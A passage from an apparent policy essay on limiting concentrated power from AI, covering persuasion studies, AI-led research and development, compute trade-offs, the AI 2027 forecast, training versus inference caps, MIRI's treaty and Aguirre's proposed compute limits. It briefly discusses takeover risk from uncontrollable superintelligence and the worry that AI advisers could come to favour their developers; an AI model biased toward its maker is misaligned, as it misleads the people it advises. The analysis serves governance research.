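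The effects also fade. In September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared for both after about four and a half months.

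If one voter in ten held such a conversation and responded as the participants did, average agreement across the electorate would move by about 1.3 points at first and by 0.2 points several months later. These points measure agreement, and a shift in agreement need not change a vote. Still, 1.3 points could matter in a close referendum if the conversations took place in the final week. A campaign could also use more instances to talk to the same people repeatedly, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

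Rivals can use the same technology. If both sides in an election had equally persuasive models, the models might cancel out much of each other's effect. Equal access could also let a small charity with a good cause compete with a rich lobby. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers would still have power, because a developer can decide which positions its models will argue for.

Suppliers also have the access and attention that an ordinary campaign lacks. About a billion people use OpenAI's products, and they start the conversations themselves. A developer that wanted to shift opinion could change how the instances already serving customers respond, without running any more of them, so a limit on internal use alone would not prevent this. 80,000 Hours worries that training could unintentionally lead AI advisers to favour the companies that built them.

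Some persuasion campaigns would need to reach only a few people. 80,000 Hours imagines a campaign tailored to each member of Congress, including an offer of superhuman help with re-election. A few thousand instances could study all 535 members closely, so money and access to their offices would matter much more than the number of instances. This kind of persuasion remains untested. The experiments involved strangers exchanging text messages, while politicians mostly deal with people they know, often in person.

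The number of instances therefore matters least for influencing opinion. Even a fairly strict cap on a company's total inference would leave it enough for a national campaign.

### How much AI research AI already does

Research is different because its results can improve the AI instances that do it. If a developer's instances find ways to build a better model, instances of that model can do more research, and the developer's small lead could become a large one.

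In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

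Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3. None was at level 5, where the AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution on its own.

OpenAI made a similar claim the same month in a post called *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities.

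Both companies are reporting on themselves. Mint notes that Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages, and outsiders can't yet check how the company rated them. Anthropic may also have reason to prefer a high figure, which could impress investors and would support its chief executive's call for the industry to slow down. The direction of the change is credible, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

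The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true speed-up could be lower, because people still supervise that work, or higher, because AI also helps with most of the rest.

The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform probably use only a small part of its compute. Benchmark figures for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro imply that 30,000 agents would fit on about 520 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 21,000 of the older H200s. Claude may need several times as many, but 21,000 H200s would be little more than 1% of a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025. If a frontier developer could run many more automated researchers than this and chooses not to, the constraint is probably something other than the chips to run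 them, perhaps human supervision or the compute for the experiments those researchers would run.

### Researchers and experiments share the chips

A researcher who thinks of a way to improve a model has to train and test models to find out whether it works. Unlike human researchers, automated ones run on the same chips as these experiments, so a firm that runs more automated researchers has fewer chips left to test their ideas.

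A production function, the economist's formula for how inputs combine into output, makes the trade-off clearer. Let L be the number of automated researchers and E the compute for experiments, both measured relative to their starting amounts. A simple formula for the rate of progress R, in which neither input can fully replace the other, is:

R = 2 × L × E / (L + E)

L, E and R all start at 1. Suppose the firm has a million H100e for research, with 100,000 initially running researchers and 900,000 running experiments.

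| H100e for researchers | H100e for experiments | L | E | Rate of progress R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 900,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 250,000 | 750,000 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 5 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 900,000 | 100,000 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The firm gains most by using a quarter of its chips to run AI researchers, which makes progress 25% faster. If it uses half, it has five times as many researchers as at the start but progresses no faster than it did then. With 900,000 researchers, most are waiting for results.

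If a more efficient model lets each chip run ten times as many researchers, the best share for researchers falls to about 10%, and progress rises to 1.8 times the starting rate. Even if researchers needed no chips and the firm used every chip for experiments, R could not exceed 2.2.

These figures depend heavily on the formula, which is an illustration, not an estimate. If automated researchers could make up for missing experiments, such as by choosing smaller and better ones, the ceiling might not exist. If the formula were instead the square root of L × E, an even split would be best, and progress would keep rising as researchers became cheaper. Which formula is closer to the truth is an open empirical question.

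This matters to anyone designing a limit. Under the first formula, an inference cap that limited the firm to 100,000 H100e for running AI researchers would reduce its progress by a fifth from the best possible level (from 1.25 to 1), and the firm could still use the other 900,000 for experiments. A compute share cap that took away half of its chips would cut progress by half.

### The AI 2027 forecast

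AI 2027's compute forecast, published in April 2025, relies on the same trade-off. In it, a leading company has about 15 million H100e by the end of 2027. The share of its compute used for experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35%. The share used to run automated researchers rises from 1% to only 6%, because more researchers would have too little compute for their experiments. Generating synthetic training data takes another 22%, far more than running the researchers.

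The forecast's best-known figure is a million copies running on that 6% at 50 times human thinking speed. Its more detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second for the last quarter of 2027. That is less than half the total output, but those copies would still amount to an enormous research staff.

A company also has to choose between running many copies of a model and running fewer, faster ones. The forecast includes estimates for 1,000 units of a hypothetical inference chip, each with the computing power of 100 H100s, running a model with ten trillion parameters. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. The faster setting makes each copy 30 times quicker but cuts total output by more than 90%, because the chips run far fewer copies at once.

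Most of the acceleration in the forecast comes from better models. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the total output of the automated researchers grows less than fourfold. Over the same period, the factor by which AI speeds up research grows from 4 to 2,000, because the models improve from superhuman programmers to systems far more capable than any human researcher. If the models didn't improve that much, the extra copies would make much less difference.

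AI 2027 calls its division of compute between uses a best guess, and its figures for later years assume the scenario's rapid progress. The forecast's scale is also well beyond anything a developer has disclosed. It has 300,000 copies doing research in the first quarter of 2027, ten times the number of agents on Anthropic's main platform in August 2026. Anthropic may run other agents elsewhere, and the two counts may not measure quite the same thing.

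### Whether the feedback is strong enough

The forecast depends on a strong feedback loop, in which each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how strong the loop is in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency affects the discovery of further improvements in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. They also produce more capable models, which then help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates on its own, with human labour and compute held fixed, if:

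a + b × c > 1

Here a is the direct effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones, b is the effect of efficiency on model capabilities, and c is the effect of those capabilities on the rate of discovery. If a + b × c is below 1, each round of improvement adds proportionally less than the one before, and progress slows unless people or chips are added. In established industries such as farming and semiconductors, a alone is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. AI research would need b × c to make up the difference.

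They then made a rough estimate with existing data. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research and development by at least 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a steady 9% would multiply productivity by 2.4, and 15% would multiply it by 4.

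So the loop was probably too weak in September 2026 to produce the kind of runaway progress that AI 2027 describes, but it would not be safe to rely on that for long.

 The estimate is rough, the 9% has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their test is also demanding because it holds compute fixed. OpenAI, by contrast, expected to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. A developer that keeps adding chips can get further ahead of its rivals without any self-sustaining acceleration, and automated researchers would add to its lead even if the feedback eventually faded.

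Cunningham and colleagues list experiment compute and inference compute among the shortages that could weaken the loop. If more capable models speed up research only when a developer can run many copies of them, slow growth in inference compute would hold back the whole process. This is the clearest way an inference cap could limit power gained through research. The cap would work much less well if experiments, rather than copies, were the main shortage, as they are in AI 2027.

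A strong loop might also stay confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training more efficient, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. The narrow capabilities could improve quickly without the broad ones, so a developer could get far ahead in building models while its fleet became only slightly better at running a ministry or winning an argument.

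## Testing what a training cap leaves out

With more chips for running models, an actor can replace more staff and may be able to do more research. A training cap doesn't restrict either use directly. It restricts the model that every instance runs, so its effect on power depends on what an actor can still do with a capped model. Four questions show where a particular cap has gaps:

1. Can an actor make up for less training by having the model think longer about each task?
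2. Can it run as many copies of the model as its chips allow?
3. Can an actor that trains nothing run a fleet on someone else's model?
4. Can inference produce material for training the next model?

For most training caps, the answer to all four questions is at least partly yes. Some gaps matter much more than others, and lawmakers can close only some of them by changing what the cap counts.

### Thinking longer instead of training more

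In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its scores on a difficult mathematics test rose when OpenAI trained it further and also when OpenAI gave it more compute for each answer.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord saw that this could undermine rules based on training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggested a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute:

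effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then lets it use 10,000 times the usual compute on a task. Those four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of extra inference compute count as 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP. That is a hundred times the EU's threshold, though the developer used only a tenth of the threshold to train the model.

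But the extra thinking also needs chips. Ord (2025) points out in a later version of the argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, that a model needing 100 times more inference per task can do only 1% as many tasks on the same hardware. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that the chips behind a frontier training run could afterwards run "millions" of copies of the model. If human-level performance depended on a hundredfold increase in thinking, the same chips could run only tens of thousands. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give governments and safety researchers some time to study them before they changed the economy.

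This is reassuring about concentrated power, but probably not for long. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), Fernando Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a model to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of several tests, falls about 73-fold per year. At that rate, a hundredfold surcharge would disappear in 13 months. The estimate is shaky. A weighted average gives about 32,000-fold per year, largely because o1 was so expensive to run. Without the score level that o1 distorts, the weighted average drops to 27-fold, and the surcharge would last 17 months. At the 13-fold yearly fall in prices that Emberson and Roodman found, the surcharge would last almost two years.

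### The price of saving a training run

Ruiloba Portilla also tested whether longer thinking can substitute for training. He collected public test results for many models and compared their scores with the number of tokens they wrote and with estimates of their training compute. Among the models released in each half-year he studied, extra tokens helped less and less, and scores stopped rising beyond a certain number. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

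Ruiloba Portilla concludes that making up for one order of magnitude less training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. This is the same ratio as in Ord's rule, since 1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43. The two disagree mainly about how far an actor can continue this trade. Ord's example requires extra inference to keep producing useful gains across four orders of magnitude, and Ruiloba Portilla doubts that a 10^24 FLOP model could get that far. Ord also recognises that the gains plateau, but he expects developers to push the plateaus back, and OpenAI's o3 model did make use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

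The figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude does not match the example Ruiloba Portilla gives for it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with ten times more compute needed 111,300 tokens. That is a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25. Both figures fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023, so his broad conclusion still holds, but legislators shouldn't write either number into a formula.

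He also counts tokens, and a larger model uses more compute per token. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that if developers scale a model's size and training data in proportion, compute per token grows with the square root of training compute. Ten times the training compute then means about 3.2 times as much compute per token. On that assumption, the smaller models in the GPQA example wrote 14.4 times as many tokens but used only about 4.6 times as much compute. A firm under a training cap might therefore need fewer extra chips than one would estimate from token counts. Many real models depart from this proportion, so the correction is only rough.

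The amount of extra thinking needed to make up for less training also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used about nine times more compute to train the larger one. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents. This comparison used only two settings per model, but across his tests, extra thinking tended to help the larger model most on the harder ones. If that pattern holds, the tasks where an owner would most want longer thinking to replace training are the ones where it does so poorly.

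His data do not cover an important exception, in which an actor makes many attempts and keeps the best instead of making one attempt longer. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in mathematics and coding, five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute can save three to four orders of magnitude of training compute. For most other tasks, they expect the benefit to run out after a saving of about two orders of magnitude. A very large fleet can therefore make up for a weaker model on problems whose answers a computer can check. For a legal strategy or a plan to reorganise a ministry, someone would have to judge the attempts.

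Ruiloba Portilla did this work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose proposed treaty depends on training thresholds. He nevertheless accepts that thresholds should account for gains from inference, and he warns that his data are sparse and come mostly from science and other subjects with checkable answers.

### Adding inference to the training count

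As a legal remedy, Pistillo and Villalobos propose that a regulator work out how much inference compute is normal for a model of a given size, convert any excess into the equivalent amount of training compute, and add it to the model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP for inference, but its developer uses 10^15. Pistillo and Villalobos count the excess as three orders of magnitude, equivalent to two orders of magnitude of training compute, which brings the model's total to 10^26 FLOP and puts it over the EU threshold. The excess is actually four orders of magnitude, but the model crosses the threshold either way.

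They expect enforcement to be difficult. If more inference can cut the training compute needed for mathematics and coding by three or four orders of magnitude, a regulator would have to monitor hundreds of small models in case someone ran them with that much inference. Ord has a more basic objection. Today's thresholds identify dangerous models, but an adjusted threshold would depend on how someone uses a model, so the same weights could be above the threshold at one company and below it at another.

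Ord suggests a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose developers have prepared them for long reasoning. The lower threshold would apply however the model was used, but it would make the rule more complicated. Regulators could also rely on tests of what a model can do with plenty of compute. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 paper, recommends such tests because an evaluation with a fixed inference budget can miss abilities that appear when the model reasons for longer. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

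All of these remedies concern how capable a single instance can be. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute as the amount used for each request, not the total across all requests. A developer could run five million instances that each use a normal amount of compute per request, and its excess under their formula would be zero. The proposal would give lawmakers a better estimate of the model's abilities, but it would not limit how many instances a developer could run.

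### Two firms with the same model

Suppose two firms each train a model up to the legal cap, using the same methods and data, so their models are identical. One firm has 10,000 H100e for inference and the other has 1,000,000. The estimate by Denain and colleagues for OpenAI implies about 15 digital workers per H100e. At that rate, the first firm would have 150,000 digital workers and the second would have 15 million.

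The larger firm can also have its instances think longer. If it uses 100 times as much compute per task as the smaller firm, it can do only the same number of tasks, but it does them better. At Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute per order of magnitude of training compute, using 100 times as much inference compute is equivalent to using 27 times as much training compute. At the rate of 1.16 from his GPQA figures, it is equivalent to using 53 times as much.

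| Firm | H100e for inference | Compute per task | Digital workers | Performs like a model trained with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller firm | 10,000 | Normal | 150,000 | The cap |
| Larger firm, many copies | 1,000,000 | Normal | 15 million | The cap |
| Larger firm, longer thinking | 1,000,000 | 100 times normal | 150,000 | 27 to 53 times the cap |

The last row holds only if scores keep rising across the whole hundredfold increase, which won't be true of every task. The firm can also mix the two approaches, using longer thinking for research and ordinary thinking for paperwork.

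The number of workers per H100e is very uncertain, but the hundredfold gap between the firms depends only on their chips. A fleet of a million H100e is realistic, since OpenAI had more than that in total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew roughly 17-fold over the preceding two years. If a fixed training cap had been binding throughout, the company could have put nearly all of that growth into inference.

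A training cap may even make chips more important to the balance of power. Without a cap, a firm that runs fewer AI instances than its rival can compete by training a better model. Once every leading developer has reached the cap, none can gain an advantage from a bigger training run, though one still could from better methods. Their relative power then depends more on how many instances they can run and how long each instance can think.

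### Fleets without a training run

A training cap restricts only actors that train models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and some of these models are quite capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24, both below the EU's threshold. If a government ran either model on 100,000 H100-equivalents to replace its clerks or read its citizens' messages, it would have no training compute to report.

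Organizations other than the leading AI developers hold many of the chips that could run such a fleet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory owned about a third of the world's total, but they divided it between frontier AI, cloud services and other internal uses. Although much of this capacity is already in use, for example by cloud customers, a cloud company or a large state could build a fleet by redirecting chips it already controls.

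A licensed model gives its developer more influence over the user. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can refuse certain requests or close the customer's account. If it hands over the weights, it can sue a customer that breaks the contract but may be unable to shut down the customer's instances. An open-weight model leaves the developer with even less control.

Ord argues that longer thinking makes freely available weights less valuable, because the user must still pay to run them. The same applies to stolen weights. This expense discourages actors that would have to rent a lot of computing power, but it is much less of an obstacle for a state that already owns 100,000 chips. A small group that needs only a few excellent answers, for example about a chemical weapon, might benefit from longer thinking, since it could afford to spend heavily on each one.

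A cap that binds every developer would still help somewhat here. It would limit how capable new open-weight models could become, and therefore the capability of fleets run by actors that don't train models themselves. It would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

### Inference that goes back into training

Developers increasingly use models to train other models. They can train a new model on synthetic data from an existing one. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model runs inference to attempt many problems and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favour the attempts that succeed. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it trained Grok 4.

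Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a developer uses one model to write training data for another of the same size and keeps the best tenth. For each token kept, the developer uses about 20 FLOP per active parameter to generate ten tokens and 6 to train on the one kept. A cap that didn't count generation would miss 77% of the total. Lawmakers can largely close this gap by defining training compute broadly, as the European Commission does.

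In principle, a developer could repeat the process and climb much further. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google DeepMind built:

1. A neural network looks at the board, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search program calls the network thousands of times to look ahead, and so finds better moves than the network would suggest alone. This step amplifies the network with inference.
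3. DeepMind trains the network to predict the choices of the search and the results of the games. The network then plays better without any search, and the cycle starts again.

The network began with random weights. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it still reached 3,055, a professional standard. Training had built much of the benefit of search into the network, so each later move could use it with little compute.

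Language models may be harder to improve this way, since most work has no measure of success as clear as winning a game. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no developer had visibly succeeded in doing it with a language model, which he took as a reason for doubt. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop are in place, because running costs are falling and developers are choosing smaller models that are cheap to run, but his data cannot show whether anyone is using one.

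Developers can also transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one through distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can save up to about 90% of the training compute. They describe a developer that trains a "teacher" model above a threshold, never releases it, and sells a smaller "student" model that stays below the threshold. If the threshold were a cap, training the teacher would be illegal unless the developer had done it before the cap took effect. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering every student of a teacher above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models.

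### The test applied to MIRI's treaty

MIRI's proposed agreement is a good case for the test because it contains one of the strictest training caps anyone has drafted. Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition of states led by the United States and China, with these limits:

- Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal.
- Further training of an existing model could use at most 10^23 FLOP, even if the model was older than the agreement.
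- Training above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller training runs would need no approval.

According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, the main limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, which about 30 models had exceeded by 2025. A coalition body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

Existing models could keep running under a training cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they consider it infeasible to stop people from using those whose weights are public. A company could run as many copies of a model as its chips allowed, and it could set no limit on how long each copy reasoned. An actor that had never trained a model could do the same.

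The agreement would restrict the feedback from inference to training much more tightly. Its definition of a training run covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data doesn't change parameters, so it may not be counted, but inspectors would see the data and code for every run above 10^22 FLOP and could reject methods not on an approved list. The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose models substantially more capable, whether people or AI instances do the research.

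A firm with a million H100e, running them at half of peak speed, could perform 10^24 FLOP in 34 minutes. No developer would use that many chips for such a small run, but the permitted training would take very little of a large fleet's time. The firm could use its chips for inference for the rest of the year, as long as it followed the agreement's rules on monitoring them.

This fits MIRI's purpose, which is to prevent human extinction from an AI system that outthinks everyone and that nobody can control. Its researchers expect that danger to come from new, more capable systems, and think more copies of a model that cannot take over the world would add much less to it. Letting existing services continue also reduces what countries would have to give up under the agreement, which gives them a reason to join. Scher and colleagues add a practical reason: it is much easier to check that nobody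 is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work.

However, they think governments must also control inference if developers have already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference or substantially automate AI development. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously meet this description. A year later, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development, by the company's own rating. People still supervised that work and chose its aims, so the condition may not yet be met. But the case for leaving inference uncontrolled is weaker than it was when they wrote the draft.

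The condition also concerns catastrophes, and a model could fall well short of it and still be useful to a ruler. A government could use existing models to watch its citizens or replace officials who might refuse orders without breaking any of the agreement's training limits. The coalition's leaders could limit the world's annual production of AI chips to stop countries from stockpiling them. That would slow the growth of all fleets, but one government or company could still have most of the chips.

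Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse features of their agreement, since it would gather AI chips in monitored facilities and track researchers. They answer that the present course is worse for freedom, because a controllable superintelligence might put unrivalled power in the hands of one to ten people. The answer is persuasive as a comparison with that outcome, but it leaves open how much power someone could gain with today's models under the agreement. They do list power concentration among the problems governments would need time to solve during a halt.

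Two of the arms treaties that MIRI cites as precedents show the difference between limiting size and limiting quantity. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons each, but didn't limit the number of tests. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads. MIRI's training cap is like the test ban, because it limits how powerful a single model can become. A rule against concentrated power would also need a limit on quantity, similar to START's limit on warheads.

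### The case for capping training anyway

The best argument for a training cap is that every instance in a fleet is limited by what its model can do. If a model cannot manage a long, open-ended project, a million copies may still fail at it. Longer thinking and repeated attempts help with some tasks, but in Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training did better at any given number of tokens. In AI 2027's forecast, better models also drive the acceleration more than extra copies do.

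The argument applies directly to power over people, because officials, soldiers and engineers can obstruct a plan only while it depends on them. If a training cap kept AI systems from doing the most demanding parts of these jobs, an employer would still need some of these people, however many instances it could run. An inference cap could not give quite the same protection, because anyone who evaded it would have a more capable model to misuse. A training cap also takes effect before there is a dangerous model to steal or copy.

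A training cap protects less against uses for which current models are already good enough. Existing AI systems out-persuaded elite debaters in text conversations, and a government does not need a better model to sort through its citizens' messages. A cap at or above the present level would come too late to prevent these uses.

The protection also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. After three years, a developer with a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP could train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^27 at the start. Lawmakers would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to keep the same limit on each copy's ability. MIRI would restrict research to slow these improvements, though its researchers acknowledge that doing so is controversial and normally a bad idea.

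## Deciding what an inference cap counts, and against whom

Lawmakers could limit the quantity of AI work in one sentence, by forbidding anyone to use more than a certain amount of compute to run AI models. Before a court could apply that limit, they would have to decide whether it covers one answer, a group of instances working together, or everything a company runs. They would also have to choose a measure, set a rule for chips that one firm owns and another rents, and decide whether work for customers counts. These choices can determine whether a firm exceeds the limit. Under one reading of a detailed proposal from 2025, the firm with five million instances is at eleven times the limit, while under another it could run five billion and never reach it.

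### One answer, one system or one actor

A cap per output limits the compute that goes into a single answer. It would stop a firm from using very long thinking to make up for less training, but the firm could still produce any number of answers.

A cap per system limits the combined inference of instances that work together, for example on one large program. It would cover a group of AI researchers that build on each other's results. It might not cover mass surveillance or persuasion, where each job can run separately.

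A per-actor cap applies to the total inference a company or government runs, whether or not the AI instances cooperate. It is the only version that limits the size of an actor's whole AI workforce.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two hard limits. The total computation behind any output, including both training and inference, could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no AI could produce outputs at a rate above 10^20 FLOP/s. Governments could adjust both numbers later. Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. He mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, which he thinks nobody could control, though he also lists concentrated power among the dangers. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, used the same 10^20 figure for computing clusters, but it only required owners to report them.

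### How the proposal traces compute

To decide what counts towards an output, Aguirre defines its compute causal graph. This contains every computation that could have changed the output if its own result had been different. For a report written by a model, the graph includes:

- the inference that produced the text;
- the training of the model and the preparation of its data;
- the work of any other model whose output went into the training data or the prompt, along with that model's own training.

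The tracing continues back to a point where a person significantly changed the input. In doubtful cases the computation counts. An operator can leave out an earlier computation that could physically have affected the output only if there is a clear reason to think it did not.

Output Compute is the total for the whole graph. The Inference Compute Rate is how fast this total grows from one output to the next:

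rate = (Output Compute of the new output − Output Compute of the previous one) / time between them

Training compute cancels out because both totals include it. Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so a single instance writing 100 tokens per second uses 1 to 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The cap is 1.7 million to 10 million times that rate.

The limits on total compute and on its rate restrict different ways of working on a hard problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential inference, in which a model extends one chain of reasoning, from parallel inference, in which it generates many independent answers. A longer chain raises the total but barely affects the rate. Parallel answers raise both if a program then picks the best one, because the rejected answers also belong to the graph. Any of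 them would have changed the choice if it had been better.

Aguirre makes an exception for human choices and doesn't count trial models that people discard on their own judgement. If a regulator applied the same exception to discarded answers, a firm could greatly reduce its count by having an employee make the final selection.

### The same fleet under four readings

Under Aguirre's definition, instances are separate unless one could affect another's output. The answers to two customers who ask unrelated questions rely on the same training but share no inference. A company could therefore serve any number of such customers without any instance coming near the cap.

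Agents that write software together are linked, because each reads code that others have written. If each instance uses 1 to 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, 1.7 million to 10 million linked instances would reach the cap.

Aguirre also offers a simpler approximation. For a model that runs at a steady rate, he equates the Inference Compute Rate with the total speed of the cluster that runs it. At the peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s that the European Commission uses, about 100,000 H100s reach 10^20 FLOP/s. The approximation works if the whole cluster is producing one series of outputs, but it overstates the rate if the cluster is hosting separate conversations. At 530 billion FLOP per token and 100 tokens per second, each instance would use about 5.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and the cluster's total is nearly two million times that.

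The table applies these readings to the firm with five million instances, each generating 100 tokens per second. The firm needs about 1.1 million H100e to run them.

| Reading | Rate that counts | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| All instances separate | 1 to 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s each | Less than a millionth |
| All instances linked | 0.5 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s | Half to three times |
| One cluster, at peak speed | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s | Eleven times |
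| Twelve equal clusters, at peak speed | 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s each | Nine-tenths |

*How to not build AGI*, in the online edition of *Keep the Future Human*, favours the linked reading, since it applies the limit to a system "of connected neural networks and other software". But a table in the appendixes prohibits any "model" that exceeds the rate, which could mean all copies of the same weights, wherever they run. The linked reading is also stricter than it looks, because doubtful computations count. Instances in one cluster can usually exchange data, so their operator would have to show that they had not influenced each other. This should be easy for customers' private chats and nearly impossible for agents that share a codebase.

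None of these readings caps the firm itself, which can split its chips into smaller clusters or divide its work among several systems that don't communicate. That is reasonable for Aguirre's purpose, because he is worried about one system that outthinks everyone. But someone worried about a company with millions of obedient AI workers would need a cap that applies to the whole company.

The rate formula can also treat a day's computation as if it happened in seconds. Suppose a million instances work for a day at 10^13 FLOP/s each, and another instance then reads all their results and writes its next output within ten seconds. The compute that contributed to its output rises by 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP from one output to the next. Dividing by ten seconds gives a rate 860 times the cap, although the whole group never ran at more than a tenth of the cap. Averaging the rate over a day would solve this.

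The limit on total compute might restrict a fleet in a way that the rate limit doesn't. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP has 9 × 10^26 left for inference. A linked system running at the maximum rate would use this up in about 104 days and then have to stop, unless a person had significantly changed the input in the meantime. This would prevent a fleet from working on one project indefinitely without human involvement. But a company might comply with the limit by having one manager revise the plan every three months.

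### Which of Osogami's objections apply to an actor-wide cap

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) argues that inference compute is an inadequate basis for regulating advanced agents. He is concerned about agents that could cause human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe, so his objections are about limits on an agent. Some of these objections lose their force when the limit applies to an actor.

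One objection to an inference cap is that many people can run the same agent on the same problem, possibly without knowing about each other. The more copies run, the more likely one is to find the best solution, or a dangerous loophole. A cap on each agent would not count the copies together. A cap on each actor would count all the copies one company runs, so the objection would apply only to copies run by different companies. Lawmakers would still have to treat firms under common ownership as one actor, or an owner could avoid the cap by dividing copies among subsidiaries.

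Osogami also asks what counts as a single run of inference. An agent can store results that another agent uses months later. This is a serious difficulty for Aguirre's compute causal graph, which would need a record of where every stored result came from. An actor-wide cap can avoid the question by counting the chips a company uses, without dividing their work into runs.

His objection about learning does apply to an actor-wide cap if the cap covers inference but not training. A developer can train a model on the results of the model's own searches, as happened with AlphaGo Zero, so the same search is both inference and preparation for training. A firm close to its limit would have an incentive to call the search training. A cap on all of the firm's compute would remove this incentive, but it would also restrict training.

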